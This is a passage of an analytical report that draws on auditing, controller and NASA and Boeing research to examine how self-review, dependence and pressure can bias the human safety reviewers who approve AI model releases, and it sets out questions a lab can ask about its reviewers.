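Heavy involvement lowered the rating by about two points. That is nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers were spread), which most behavioural researchers would call a large effect. The relationship with the audit committee made no significant difference, whether or not Tim had been heavily involved. The researchers had expected a close relationship to make reporting easier. They suggest participants may also have thought a stronger committee would be less forgiving, although they consider this unlikely.

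The participants did not expect the committee to discover the problem by itself, rating the chance at 3.83 out of 9 for the stronger committee and 3.32 for the weaker one. A board in this position depends on someone telling it about the problem. If that person also made the mistake, a good relationship with them may not be enough.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of advice, because in the heavy-involvement version Tim also made management decisions, which the IIA says auditors should not make, and had a performance assessment to worry about. Participants were also predicting what someone else would do. De Zwaan and colleagues chose this wording because people tend to answer sensitive questions more truthfully when asked about others, but the result still measures auditors' expectations, not their conduct.

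Tim's situation is plausible, however. In the same questionnaire, auditors answered questions about their real jobs and on average reported close to "limited" responsibility for deciding how their company should respond to risks. De Zwaan and colleagues also quote an auditor from an earlier British study who said, "I came in and implemented a business risk management system". If that system failed, the auditor would have to report a failure of their own work.

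### Evidence that advisers can stay objective

Some researchers have found little or no harm from combining the roles. Nkansa and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nair and colleagues, which suggests that auditors stay independent and objective when companies restrict them to advising. Together with the Australian results, this might mean that making decisions causes the harm and that advice alone is safe.

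The 2018 experiment is a reason for doubt, because those auditors had only consulted and were still more lenient about their own work. The two findings may be compatible, since a measure of objectivity across the whole job could easily miss a bias that appears only when reviewers judge their own recommendations. There is too little research to settle the matter. Of the 77 studies that Nkansa and colleagues reviewed, 34 dealt mainly with assurance, 28 with consulting and only 15 with the roles that auditors should avoid.

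Auditors who work inside a company can still respond to warning signs of fraud. *Internal Auditors' Evaluation of Fraud Factors in Planning an Audit* (2008) compared internal auditors in a self-assessment role with others doing due diligence, the investigation before a deal. Both groups considered managers' performance incentives, which can tempt managers to commit fraud, and adjusted their audit plans accordingly. They responded differently to the quality of the audit committee. The auditors were not reviewing their own advice, so the study is better evidence against bias from loyalty to an employer than against bias from self-review.

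Sokupa (2025), in *Ensuring objectives in their dual role of assurance and consulting services*, interviewed internal auditors who did both kinds of work at South African companies. They knew that doing both could threaten their objectivity, which they valued, and they emphasised the need to remain professional. This is encouraging, but interviews are a poor way to detect bias from self-review, because an auditor who remembers a control as better than it is would sincerely report having judged it fairly.

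Other people may notice a dual role but do little about it. In a 2001 experiment by DeZoort and colleagues, which 湯下 summarises, 76 external auditors judged how much to rely on a company's internal auditors. They regarded internal auditors who mainly did consulting as less objective, but relied on them just as much. They planned more audit hours of their own only if the internal auditors could also earn incentive pay. Directors who read a safety report might likewise recognise that its author advised the builders, yet still give its conclusions full weight.

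湯下 warns against treating any of these results as a direct measurement of objectivity. External auditors' ratings show how objective internal auditors appear. Internal auditors' responses to a written case show their judgments, but the wording of the case, the choice of participants and the lack of real consequences can all affect those judgments. A safety reviewer with a real launch date and real colleagues could be more biased than the participants in these experiments, or more careful because a mistake could do great harm.

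### What advisers know that newcomers do not

A company could avoid self-review by giving every review to someone who had no part in the work, but that person may also miss problems. Carrasco (2016) planted errors in audit files and asked junior auditors to find them. Those who had first done some basic audit tasks found more of the mechanical errors than those who only reviewed.

Memory can help reviewers as well as mislead them. *Auditors’ memory of internal control information* (2006) starts from the theory that people take in more when a task demands more attention. On this view, an auditor who fills in a questionnaire about a company's controls should learn more about them than one who reads a completed questionnaire. Likewise, an engineer who helped design a filter may know which unusual inputs are likely to defeat it.

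Mechanical errors are easier to handle, though, because a reviewer who spots one has little reason to argue about it. Practice at a task may help someone find a missing test result without helping them decide whether a known weakness is acceptable. This suggests letting advisers help search for flaws but having someone else judge how serious those flaws are.

Helping plan the tests can also affect how much a reviewer trusts the results. 湯下 describes a 2016 experiment in which Pike and colleagues gave 107 external auditors a case about a client's internal audit team. Those who had helped plan the team's work considered it more objective, and relied on it more, than those who had not. They may have been right, since their help could have improved the plan. But a safety reviewer may also trust a good result because they chose the model's tests, and be slow to ask what those tests left out.

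### Questions to ask about a release

Asking reviewers whether they feel objective will not reveal self-review. It is better to take one safeguard at a time and trace who influenced it. These questions can help:

1. **Who designed the safeguard, and who recommended it?** Include people who only gave advice in a meeting, and note who argued against the alternatives. Somebody who won that argument has more to lose if the safeguard turns out to be inadequate.

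2. **Who chose the tests and the pass mark?** A reviewer may have had no part in building a filter but have decided which attacks it had to withstand. Check whether they set the pass mark before or after they saw the results.

3. **Who decided how serious each flaw was?** Find a flaw that the testers reported and the reviewer accepted, and ask whether it was in something the reviewer had recommended. If so, ask a specialist who gave no advice on that safeguard to rate the same flaw without seeing the first rating.

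4. **Did the reviewer examine what the builders made?** Ask which version they looked at and what had changed since the original recommendation. If they can describe the plan but not the changes, they may have reviewed it from memory.

5. **Which other safeguards does this one depend on?** A reviewer who stays out of the decision on their own filter may still judge the monitoring that has to make up for its misses.

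6. **Who judges the model when it comes back?** OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, can find safeguards inadequate and suggest stronger ones. If the builders follow its suggestions and apply again, the group has to judge safeguards that it proposed. The first review may have been free of self-review, but the second is not.

7. **Who would report a failure after release?** If it is the person who recommended the safeguard, find out whether anyone else would see the evidence and could take it to the board.

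8. **Who now judges the safeguards sufficient?** Compare this name with the answers to the other questions. If it appears among them, write down which judgments it affects, because a reviewer may be too close to one safeguard and still be the best person to assess another.

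## Find where reviewers depend on the people they review

A safety reviewer who gave no advice on a model may still depend on its builders for an early copy of the model, an explanation of a strange test result or praise to a manager. The builders can be slow to provide these, so the reviewer may soften a bad report even with no advice of their own to defend.

Of the groups researchers have studied, controllers are the closest counterparts to safety staff. A controller in a business unit (a part of a company with its own managers and results) gets much of the information for both advice and reports from the unit's managers. Safety staff who work inside a model project are in a similar position.

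### Sathe's four types of controller

Much of the research starts from Vijay Sathe's 1982 book *Controller Involvement in Management*, which distinguished involvement from independence. An involved controller takes part in managers' decisions, recommends what to do and challenges plans before the managers commit to them. An independent controller stays objective towards the managers and makes sure the unit's financial reports and controls are sound. Steens, de Bont and Roozen (2020) explain in *Influence of governance regime on controller roles* that controllers who are too involved may start defending the managers, while those who are too independent may hear about a decision too late to prevent a mistake.

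*Why Controllers Compromise on their Fiduciary Duties* (Eskenazi, Hartmann and Rietdijk, 2016) summarises Sathe's four ways to set up the controller's job. The safety-team examples and weaknesses in this table are illustrations.

| Type | What the controller does | Counterpart in a safety team | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involved | Puts helping the managers first | An engineer who works with the builders daily and writes a short report at the end | Takes the builders' side |
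| Independent | Puts reporting to head office first | A tester who sees only finished models | Finds problems late |
| Split | Two people do one job each | One engineer advises and another reports | The one who reports knows less about the model |
| Strong | One person does both jobs fully | A lead who helps build safeguards and also reports on them | Needs someone who can resist pressure |

Sathe regarded the strong controller as the ideal. Verstegen, De Loo and colleagues (2007) note in *Classifying Controllers by Activities* that Sathe thought only strong controllers could balance both kinds of task.

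It is unclear how many such people there are. Verstegen and colleagues asked graduates of Dutch training programmes for controllers how much time they spent on 37 activities. The 339 who replied fell into two groups. "Information adapters" (55%) designed control systems, supported change and wrote reports for people inside and outside the company. "Watchmen" (45%) looked after the accounting systems and monitored risks. *Is de 'strong controller' in aantocht?* (Van Veen-Dirks and De Loo, 2011) later analysed answers from 159 Dutch controllers and again found two groups. Both combined service to managers with financial control, but neither seemed to have the balance that Sathe wanted.

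These surveys show that people with the same job title can do very different work, and that reporting and helping with change often go together. A company may therefore give someone a dual role without deciding to. The surveys counted tasks and did not check whether reports were accurate, so they cannot show whether strong controllers do the job well.

Boards tend to want controllers to be both independent and involved. Steens and colleagues gave 73 members of Dutch supervisory boards a case about a company with disappointing results. Some read that the company was listed in New York under strict rules, and others that it was listed in Amsterdam under looser ones. Both groups wanted a controller with substantial independence and substantial involvement. When they had to place the controller on a single scale between the two, they leaned towards independence, more clearly in the New York group.

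The experiment measured what directors would like from controllers, so it is little evidence of whether controllers can provide it. Steens and colleagues concluded that the roles potentially conflict, but they calculated the conflict from how strongly each director wanted both, and did not ask controllers what it was like to work for such a board.

### When head office asks for more

A controller with two bosses may face role conflict, where meeting one boss's demands makes it harder to meet the other's. For instance, the unit's manager may want an optimistic forecast while head office wants a cautious one. The controller may also face role ambiguity, or not knowing what people expect, if head office asks for "any serious concern" without explaining what counts as serious.

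A company that doubts a business unit's figures might remind the unit's controller that head office comes first. Earlier research suggested that this would improve financial reports. In *Balancing the dual responsibilities of business unit controllers*, Maas and Matějka (2009) argued from field interviews and previous studies that it could also do harm. They expected controllers with a stronger duty to head office to face more role conflict and ambiguity, which could make them more tolerant of misreporting.

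In a survey of 134 business unit controllers, those with a stronger duty to head office had more role conflict and more role ambiguity, and both were related to data misreporting in the unit.

Adding a control duty without removing the duty to help the local team may therefore backfire. Suppose a lab tells a project's safety engineers to report every serious concern to the board. They still sit with the builders, have to help them launch on time, and need the project lead's support for a promotion. Now they also have to satisfy the board. An engineer who cannot satisfy everyone might decide that a worrying test result is not serious enough to report.

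Maas and Matějka's survey cannot prove that this happens, because it was done only once and relied on controllers' self-reports. Head office may emphasize control more in units where it already suspects bad figures. Controllers there would feel more conflict and see more misreporting, even if the emphasis caused neither. Controllers who are unhappy at work might also give more negative answers to every question.

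A stronger duty to head office went with more conflict, and more conflict went with more misreporting. Another reason for caution is that the same duty may also discourage misreporting directly. If that benefit outweighs the harm done through conflict, the company still gains. In their review of earlier work, Eskenazi and colleagues cite the same paper as evidence that emphasis on *local* duties goes with more padding in budgets. A lab would therefore be wrong to respond to the finding by weakening its reviewers' duty to report.

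### Pressure to pad a budget

Experiments on budgets show in more detail how managers put pressure on controllers. Managers who expect head office to judge them against a target have a reason to make that target easy. They can forecast low sales and high costs, then beat the forecast with ordinary performance. Accountants call this padding "budgetary slack".

Many accountants will break company policy if a superior tells them to. Davis, DeZoort and Kopp (2006), in *The Effect of Obedience Pressure and Perceived Responsibility*, ran an experiment with 77 management accountants. When a superior pressured them, almost half created budgetary slack, although an explicit company policy prohibited it. Most saw the ethical conflict, so pointing it out would probably not have helped much.

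In *Why business unit controllers create budget slack*, Hartmann and Maas (2010) used an experiment with 136 management accountants to test whether controllers who take part in a unit's decisions are more likely to give in to its manager. Hartmann (2014), in *Finance*, describes the case that participants read. Splash, a soft drink and ice cream business unit, will probably miss its profit target for 2004. Its general manager, Gerard van Dinkel, and its controller, Wouter Simons, both believe the unit can earn a 13.5% return on investment in 2005, but van Dinkel asks Simons for a budget with a target of 11%. Missing the target twice in a row would look bad, and Splash's managers would lose their bonuses again.

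The only way to reach 11% is to use unrealistic estimates of sales and costs, and head office is very unlikely to find out. Participants judged how likely Simons was to write the false budget. The researchers varied how much Simons had taken part in the unit's strategic decisions and how hard van Dinkel pushed. In a separate questionnaire, they measured participants' Machiavellianism, usually described as a willingness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Hartmann treats it here as a tendency to give in to powerful people.

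Involvement made participants who scored high on Machiavellianism more likely to give in to pressure, and those who scored low less likely. Perhaps some people want to protect their place in management's decisions, while others feel more responsible for the plan and more able to object.

Involvement doesn't always make controllers more likely to go along with a manager. In the 2010 experiment, taking the low scorers out of the unit's decisions would have removed a source of resistance. Hartmann's 2014 article describes only how involvement, pressure and personality together lead controllers to go along.

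A lab would struggle to use this to choose reviewers, because anyone willing to manipulate others has a good reason to give flattering answers on a personality test. As in the Australian study of Tim, the chief internal auditor, participants were also predicting what a fictional colleague would do, and nobody's job was at risk. A lab could more easily change the reviewer's situation. Simons could write a false budget because head office would never see the real estimates. A reviewer who knows that someone else will see the raw test results is less able to oblige a project lead.

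### Sympathy for the manager, measured in the brain

A controller may misreport out of sympathy for a manager in real trouble, even if the manager makes no threats. Eskenazi and colleagues studied whether people who respond more strongly to others' emotions are more likely to misreport for a manager's benefit.

The participants were 29 professional controllers recruited from courses at two Dutch universities, with an average of almost nine years' experience. Each read six short cases in which a manager asked a controller to do something improper, and rated how likely they would be to do it, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). In three cases the manager mainly wanted to help the organisation, for example by saving an important project. In the other three the manager had something personal at stake. In one of these, a manager named Jim has run his unit well all year, but a production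 problem in December is about to cost him a bonus he was counting on, and he has family problems. He asks the controller to improve the result by releasing some of the money the unit had set aside for a possible future cost. The accounting rules could be read as allowing or forbidding this.

One to five weeks later, the controllers visited a laboratory for an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They watched short films of actors' faces showing emotions and, for comparison, of moving abstract shapes. When a person is at rest, many cells in the brain areas that control movement fire together, producing a wave of 8 to 13 cycles a second. The wave weakens when the person moves or watches someone else move. The researchers treated a larger drop in this wave while a controller watched faces as a sign of a more active mirror neuron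 system, a set of brain regions that respond both to a person's own actions and to other people's.

The average rating was 3.33, so most participants were somewhat unwilling to help. Controllers with a larger drop gave higher ratings, but mainly when the manager had something personal at stake. When the manager was acting for the organisation, the brain measure was not clearly related to the ratings. The difference between the two kinds of case was statistically significant (p = 0.039, meaning chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time).

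Eskenazi and colleagues suggest that the weakness has a biological origin and that companies could consider such findings when selecting controllers. These are large conclusions to draw from a study of 29 people, in which a few different answers could have changed the result. A correlation also doesn't establish a biological origin, because years of working closely with people might change how someone's brain responds to faces. In Jim's case, where the researchers reported a clear correlation, the brain measure accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the ratings.

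It is also uncertain what the EEG measured. Eskenazi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about what mirror neurons do and how to measure them. They also gave the same controllers a standard empathy questionnaire, and the scores had only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship with the brain measure. No lab should reject a reviewer because of a brain scan, or assume that a cold person will be honest. The cases may be more useful than the recordings because they illustrate how pressure can come from a likeable colleague with a reasonable complaint when the rules leave some room for judgment.

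### Controllers who stay close and still object

Other evidence suggests that controllers can work closely with managers without manipulating the figures. Who manages the controller may matter more. *Creatief met controllers* (Bakker, 2010) reports on a Dutch survey of more than 700 finance professionals. Many admitted to earnings management, which means timing or moving income and costs to make profits look better or steadier. For instance, 55% had at least sometimes put off necessary spending to influence sales or profit, and 45% had brought income forward.

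A survey compared controllers who worked for a business unit's management with controllers on loan to a unit from a central finance department. Those who worked for the unit's management were 11 percentage points more likely to adjust reports in its favour, or even to break head office's rules. Jan Bouwens, an accounting professor who co-wrote the survey, said they did so two to three times as often. Together, these figures imply rates of roughly 17 to 22% for controllers under unit management and 6 to 11% for those on loan.

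This seems to contradict Maas and Matějka, since a stronger tie to head office went with better reporting. But besides having an extra duty to head office, controllers on loan from a central department have a manager outside the unit, which may make them less dependent on the local manager. This explanation fits both findings, though neither survey tested it. Companies may also lend out their more experienced controllers, or keep central control of units that already report well, and either could explain the better reporting.

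The survey did not ask how much money was involved. Paul Kelder, who chaired the Dutch controllers' association, pointed out that some of the adjustments may have been trivial and that many figures rest on honest estimates. Bouwens thought stricter internal rules would do little, because controllers often accommodate the manager's wishes without noticing. If the chief financial officer demands more cautious figures, the controller may not see what was wrong with the earlier figures and may only feel more stress.

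*The influence of management accountants on managerial decisions* explains that supervision by head office can weaken a controller's emotional attachment to the unit, but may also reduce the controller's say in the unit's decisions. That loss could be serious, because in another survey, of 177 controllers, Bouwens's *What makes a good controller?* found that those with more influence showed more initiative, managed earnings less and were less likely to leave.

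This is some of the best evidence that involvement doesn't have to corrupt controllers. But it is only an association, and honest managers may be more willing to listen to their controllers. Controllers can also be involved without having influence. A controller who attends every meeting but changes nothing, which researchers call "pseudo-participation", may become loyal to the managers without gaining any power to correct them.

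Bouwens also asked whether it helps to hold controllers accountable to a higher department. Role conflict was associated with more earnings management, as Maas and Matějka's results would suggest, but also with more initiative and a greater likelihood of leaving. Role ambiguity had no clear association with any of the three. Bouwens used a statistical interaction to test whether the effects of role conflict depended on accountability.

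The results differed for each outcome:

| Outcome | Role conflict | Accountability to a higher department | Interaction between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative | More | More | Negative |
| Earnings management | More | No clear link | No clear effect |
| Likelihood of leaving | Greater | Greater | Negative, but only marginally significant |

The negative interaction for initiative means that the link between accountability and initiative weakened as role conflict increased. A controller who answers to a higher department may be quicker to act on a mistake, but less so if the local manager's demands conflict with the department's. The interaction for leaving suggests that accountability might make role conflict easier to bear, but the evidence is weak.

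Earnings management is the outcome most relevant to a release sign-off, and the interaction was not significant for it. Bouwens therefore provides no good evidence that answering to a higher department protects a controller's figures from the effects of role conflict, though a survey of 177 people could have missed a modest benefit. Bouwens gives the direction of each association but not its size, and all the factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in initiative and a quarter of the variation in earnings management. These results do not justify relying on a new reporting line to make up for a role conflict that the company has left in place.

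Bouwens concluded that controllers can do what companies expect of them only where the organisation tolerates dissent. Steens and colleagues cite a study by Chang and others in which most of the firms managed to combine the conflicting finance roles, sometimes with benefits for both. Conflict between the roles may be unavoidable, but companies seem to differ in how much someone risks by objecting.

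### Signs of dependence at an AI lab

None of these researchers studied AI labs, so the signs below are inferences from what happened to controllers. Few of these signs will appear on a lab's organisation chart. Following one reviewer through one release is more useful, because it can show what the reviewer needed, who could provide it and what those people wanted in return.

The place to start is when somebody first promised the model to customers or booked the announcement, and whether anyone had asked the reviewers by then how long their tests would take. If the launch date came first, the review gets whatever time is left, and a reviewer who asks for another week becomes the person who delayed the launch. It also matters whether a review has ever moved a launch date. Requests such as the two that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee made count for more if the company can show what happened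 next.

The reviewers' goals may include the launch. An engineer whose written objectives for the year are "ship the model in March" and "report all serious risks" has a role conflict. A company can check for role ambiguity by describing the same worrying test result to two reviewers separately and asking whom they would tell, how soon, and whether they could delay the release. If their answers differ, the company has not made their duty clear.

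The next step is to find out who rates the reviewers. The head of safety may be the official rater, while the project lead supplies the comments that decide a bonus or promotion. Bakker's figures are a reason to check who manages the reviewer day to day, as well as who the official manager is. It also matters which jobs reviewers usually move to next. A reviewer who hopes to join the training team in six months already depends on that team, even if it has no say in this year's rating. The careers of internal auditors raise the same problem.

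Reviewers also need access to the model and computing time to test it. They may want a version without its usual refusals, training records, or several days on scarce chips. For each of these, it helps to know who can refuse the request and how long the last one took, because a project lead may be able to block a test just by delaying it for two weeks. If the computing time comes out of the project's own share, each extra test leaves less for the builders, and a reviewer who has used up their goodwill on one test may not ask for another.

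Some dependence is harder to remove. A lab can give reviewers their own computing time and copies of its training records, but only the builders may know why they changed the training data in the last week. A reviewer who keeps away from them could, like the independent controller, hear about decisions too late. If the builders don't explain a change, the reviewer depends on them less when the reviewer can report this and the release waits for an answer than when the reviewer has to guess the reason.

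Personal appeals can also influence a reviewer, so it is worth finding out whose bonus or promotion depends on the release and whether those people speak to the reviewer alone before the report is final. For example, the project lead may be the reviewer's friend and have worked every weekend since spring, and the test result may be borderline. It would then be worth asking another reviewer, who has not heard the lead's appeal, to read the same result.

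Finally, an organization can compare the reviewers' advice with what the builders did about it. It can sort the last ten objections into those that led to a change, those the builders answered with evidence, and those that disappeared from later drafts without an answer. If reviewers attend all the meetings but most of their objections disappear, they are involved but lack influence. The organization can also check whether reviewers raise objections as often as they did a year ago, because a falling number could mean that the models are getting safer or that the reviewers have stopped trying.

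## Check how far findings about auditors apply to a team that can block a release

The auditors and controllers in these studies could write a critical report, but hardly any of them could stop a project, as a safety team with a vote on a release can. Before a lab copies a rule from the audit profession, it should ask whether people who can block a release would behave as the auditors did.

None of the experiments described so far tested people who could block a release. The nearest evidence comes from official investigations of NASA and Boeing, where staff did hold approval power.

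### How a release approver differs from an auditor

An auditor tells managers that a control is weak, and the managers decide what to do. If they do nothing, the auditor can complain to the board, but the work usually continues in the meantime. An approver who finds a safeguard weak can hold the model back until the builders fix it. This power should help with the problem of controllers who attended every meeting and changed nothing, because builders have to answer someone who can refuse them. It also gives everyone who wants the launch a reason to pressure one person or team, so the audit studies probably understate the pressure on an approver.

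Approvers also have past decisions to defend. Suppose an approver released the last model with a filter that missed 4% of dangerous questions. Refusing the next model for the same miss rate would mean admitting that the earlier decision was wrong. The approver therefore faces a self-review threat even if they never advised the builders, and the threat may grow with each release.

Timing adds to the pressure. Auditors mostly examine systems that are already running, and a finding about last year's payment controls seldom costs the company a day's sales. A release review comes just before the launch, when everyone can see what the company would lose by testing for another week. The harm those tests might prevent is uncertain, and nobody will know whether they prevented it.

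Auditors also have firmer standards to judge against, which the IIA calls "established criteria". Accountants settled the rules on obsolete stock long ago, but auditors in the experiments still favoured the side they advised where the rules left room for judgment. AI companies are still writing their safety thresholds. OpenAI had published no standard for safeguards at the Critical threshold when it concluded that GPT-6 Astra might have reached that threshold. Vaguer standards leave more room for bias in either direction, since a reviewer who dislikes a model can also use them to hold it back. If the approvers help write the thresholds, they can change them as well as decide whether a model has reached them.

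A company that wants a fresh auditor can usually hire one, but few people can judge a frontier model. This shortage doesn't make a reviewer less biased, and it makes replacing the reviewer a worse remedy because the new one may know much less. The shortage may also protect reviewers, since a specialist whom every lab wants to hire can risk annoying a project lead, and probably has more freedom to do so than most controllers had.

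The last difference is that many safety staff took the job because they think advanced AI could do enormous harm, while few people become internal auditors out of a comparable fear. This conviction may protect a reviewer's objectivity. Burt suggests that auditors resist bias better when reminded of their profession, and the same might be true of reviewers who see themselves as guarding the public.

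Conviction can also distort a reviewer's judgment. A reviewer who thinks a careful lab must stay ahead of careless rivals may feel there is a safety reason to approve a doubtful model. Another, who thinks nobody should build such models, may reject a sound one. We can't tell from the audit studies which is more common, so a lab should not assume that commitment to safety makes its approvers objective.

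### Why approval is a management decision

The audit profession lets auditors move fairly easily between checking and advising, but it is stricter about letting them make management decisions. When the Institute of Internal Auditors replaced its older standards, it put less emphasis on the distinction between assurance and consulting but kept the rule against taking on management responsibility.

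A team that approves a release decides for the company, committing it to a course of action and accepting the remaining risk on its behalf. The approval is also a control, which the IIA defines as any action that managers, the board or others take to manage risk. The team therefore cannot also give the board independent assurance that the control works, just as a clerk who authorises payments cannot audit them.

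At present, an approver has to decide how many misses are tolerable in a product that the company badly wants to sell. This is a manager's trade-off, whereas an auditor compares evidence with a threshold. The approver's job would be nearly the same as an auditor's if the thresholds were so exact that any competent person would reach the same answer.

Safety staff can still approve releases, since someone has to and they may do it better than a product manager would. But if they do, the board needs someone else to tell it whether the approvals are sound, such as the internal audit function that Schuett recommends. Safety staff who only make recommendations, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, are closer to auditors, at least if the CEO really weighs those recommendations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided jointly with the CEO under the May 2025 policy, was making management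 decisions.

Companies sometimes give auditors such responsibilities. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* (2016), since replaced, allowed a head of audit to also take responsibility for compliance or risk management, but only with safeguards to protect independence. At a lab, the obvious safeguard would be for someone outside the safety team to assess its approvals.

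### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing shortly after launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined why NASA had kept flying and concluded that the agency's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

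NASA's headquarters safety office had formal power to approve shuttle launches, and signed a certificate of flight readiness before each one. But the safety organisations that supported the shuttle got most of their money from the shuttle programme, which "bought" safety services from them. The programme's budget affected how much checking it received and paid the people who did the checking.

The safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. They could either accept the programme's conclusions or argue in a committee against people who almost always had more information. The investigators found that the safety staff in the key meetings during Columbia's last flight were "largely silent".

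The head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson Space Center in Houston held four roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. This person advised the programme on safety and also ran a safety review for headquarters before each launch, and so had to independently assess "his own activities". The investigators called the review only marginally effective, mainly because it lacked independent analysis. They did not measure how much the dual role had biased anyone's judgment.

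The foam strikes illustrate how one approval can make the next one easier. Foam hit a booster rocket on a shuttle flight in October 2002. At the readiness review for the following flight, managers explained the strike away by restating earlier assessments, and approved the launch. That flight went well, and nobody discussed the strike at the review for Columbia. When Columbia was already in orbit with a damaged wing, the chair of the mission's management team looked up the earlier reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

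NASA's experience also shows that exceptions can weaken written standards. The agency listed 4,222 critical hazards, meaning component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. It had granted waivers, or formal exceptions, for 3,233 of them, and more than 36% of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. After labs write their thresholds, they will still have to decide who may grant exceptions and how long an exception lasts.

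NASA tried to make its safety staff independent by creating new safety offices after the Apollo fire of 1967 and the Challenger accident of 1986, but it left their funding tied to the programmes they oversaw, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Congress's audit office recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA never introduced it. In 2002, a task force proposed giving an independent safety team one of "three keys" needed for a launch, so that it could stop any flight. The board thought the proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent team should be able to halt launch preparations.

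The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would, among other things, set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, gave the reason in an article by Warwick: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

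Auditors keep their distance from the work they assess, whereas the investigators wanted the approver to own the technical rules and be good at engineering. They criticised NASA for separating its system safety engineers from mainstream engineering, which left those engineers too weak to influence designs. They did want approval kept separate from responsibility for money and deadlines.

One of their models was the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rocket launches for the US Air Force. Its staff follow a launch from the first design requirements to the post-flight review, run their own laboratory tests, and certify in a letter that the rocket is ready. The investigators reported that 2.9% of launches with this checking failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and the two groups of rockets may have differed in other ways,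 so the checking may not explain the whole gap. Still, the example is evidence against the idea that an approver must stay away from a project until the end.

NASA made its chief engineer the technical authority. In 2006 the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were still worried about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. The safety staff now spoke up, but they could not stop a launch the administrator wanted.

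In a text published by SpaceRef, critics also complained that NASA had relaxed some of the conditions for flying again, accepting a "best-effort" where it had first promised to meet a standard. They wrote that turning a requirement into a goal under pressure signals to everyone "that nothing is mandatory". A lab could be tempted to do the same if a model it urgently wants to release falls slightly short of a threshold.

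### Boeing employees who approve aircraft for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some manufacturers' employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Boeing pays its representatives, but they must act independently of the company when they do the FAA's work. They may be the closest counterpart to safety staff who approve their own employer's models. The main difference is that the FAA can withdraw this authority, whereas most labs have no regulator that could do so.

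Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down, more than 20 times on the first flight. The US House Transportation Committee found that one of the representatives had asked about repeated MCAS activation while Boeing was developing the aircraft. Boeing's engineers and test pilots decided that it would be no worse than a single activation, and left this reasoning out of the formal certification records.

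Boeing surveyed its employees who served as FAA representatives in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the 737 MAX. More than 520 people took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of those said it had happened more than once. In their comments, respondents blamed high workloads, schedules and the "dual role" of being both an FAA representative and a Boeing technical expert.

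Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's CEO, told the committee that 97% of the employees surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures can be right, so a lab should not treat a well-known complaints procedure as evidence that its approvers are free of pressure. The survey recorded what people perceived, so it doesn't show how many approvals were wrong.

A witness named Kucera described a sharper conflict to the Senate Commerce Committee. Kucera's job was to prepare GE aircraft engines to pass conformity tests and also to conduct those tests for the FAA, which Kucera said "would cross a line that should not be crossed". A safety engineer is in the same position if they improve a model until it passes a test and then run the test that decides its release.

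The regulator was under pressure too. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on its representatives.

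In 2021, Boeing separated the administration of its representatives from its design engineers and business units. It added an ombudsperson for the representatives a year later. Congress had ordered an expert review in a 2020 law, and the panel interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA. It published its findings in February 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*.

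The panel thought the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide whom to furlough. Some supervisors who influenced engineers' pay also took part in the yearly audit of those engineers' approvals. Other engineers had hardly met their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones. Boeing's organisation chart would have made these engineers look more independent than they were.

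Separation also had drawbacks. Some representatives and other engineers became hesitant to discuss compliance with each other, and some people treated a heated discussion as interference. The FAA panel advised Boeing to make clear that representatives could mentor colleagues and help them prepare their evidence without undue influence. Experienced representatives were also leaving faster than Boeing replaced them, and the FAA had a similar shortage among the staff who oversaw them. Labs that separate their few specialists from the builders could face the same reluctance to talk and the same shortage of experienced staff.

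It is hard to tell how well the reforms have worked. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* describes a later survey commissioned by Boeing, in which 24.1% of respondents expressed some concern. The number of concerns seemed to be falling, but the two surveys did not use the same questions, so the change from 39% to 24.1% can't be treated as a measured improvement. Boeing gave the expert panel no figures on whether its measures worked. AIN (2024) reported that, according to a government audit, the FAA had not made Boeing supply enough detail about allegations of undue pressure and had not set criteria for returning approval powers to Boeing.

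### Which audit findings carry over

NASA and Boeing were investigated because people had died. The investigators knew how the decisions had turned out, and they did not look for approvers elsewhere who had refused under similar pressure. We can therefore use the two cases to help explain how an approval can fail, but not to estimate how often approvals fail.

In the table, "strongly" means that the reasons behind a finding apply to release approvers at least as much as to auditors or controllers. The original evidence may still be limited, as with the small experiment by Gramling and colleagues.

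| Audit finding or rule | Carries over | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors were more lenient about a deficiency related to their own consulting (Gramling and colleagues). | Strongly | Approvers also have to decide how serious a flaw is, and unfinished thresholds leave them more room to be lenient. |
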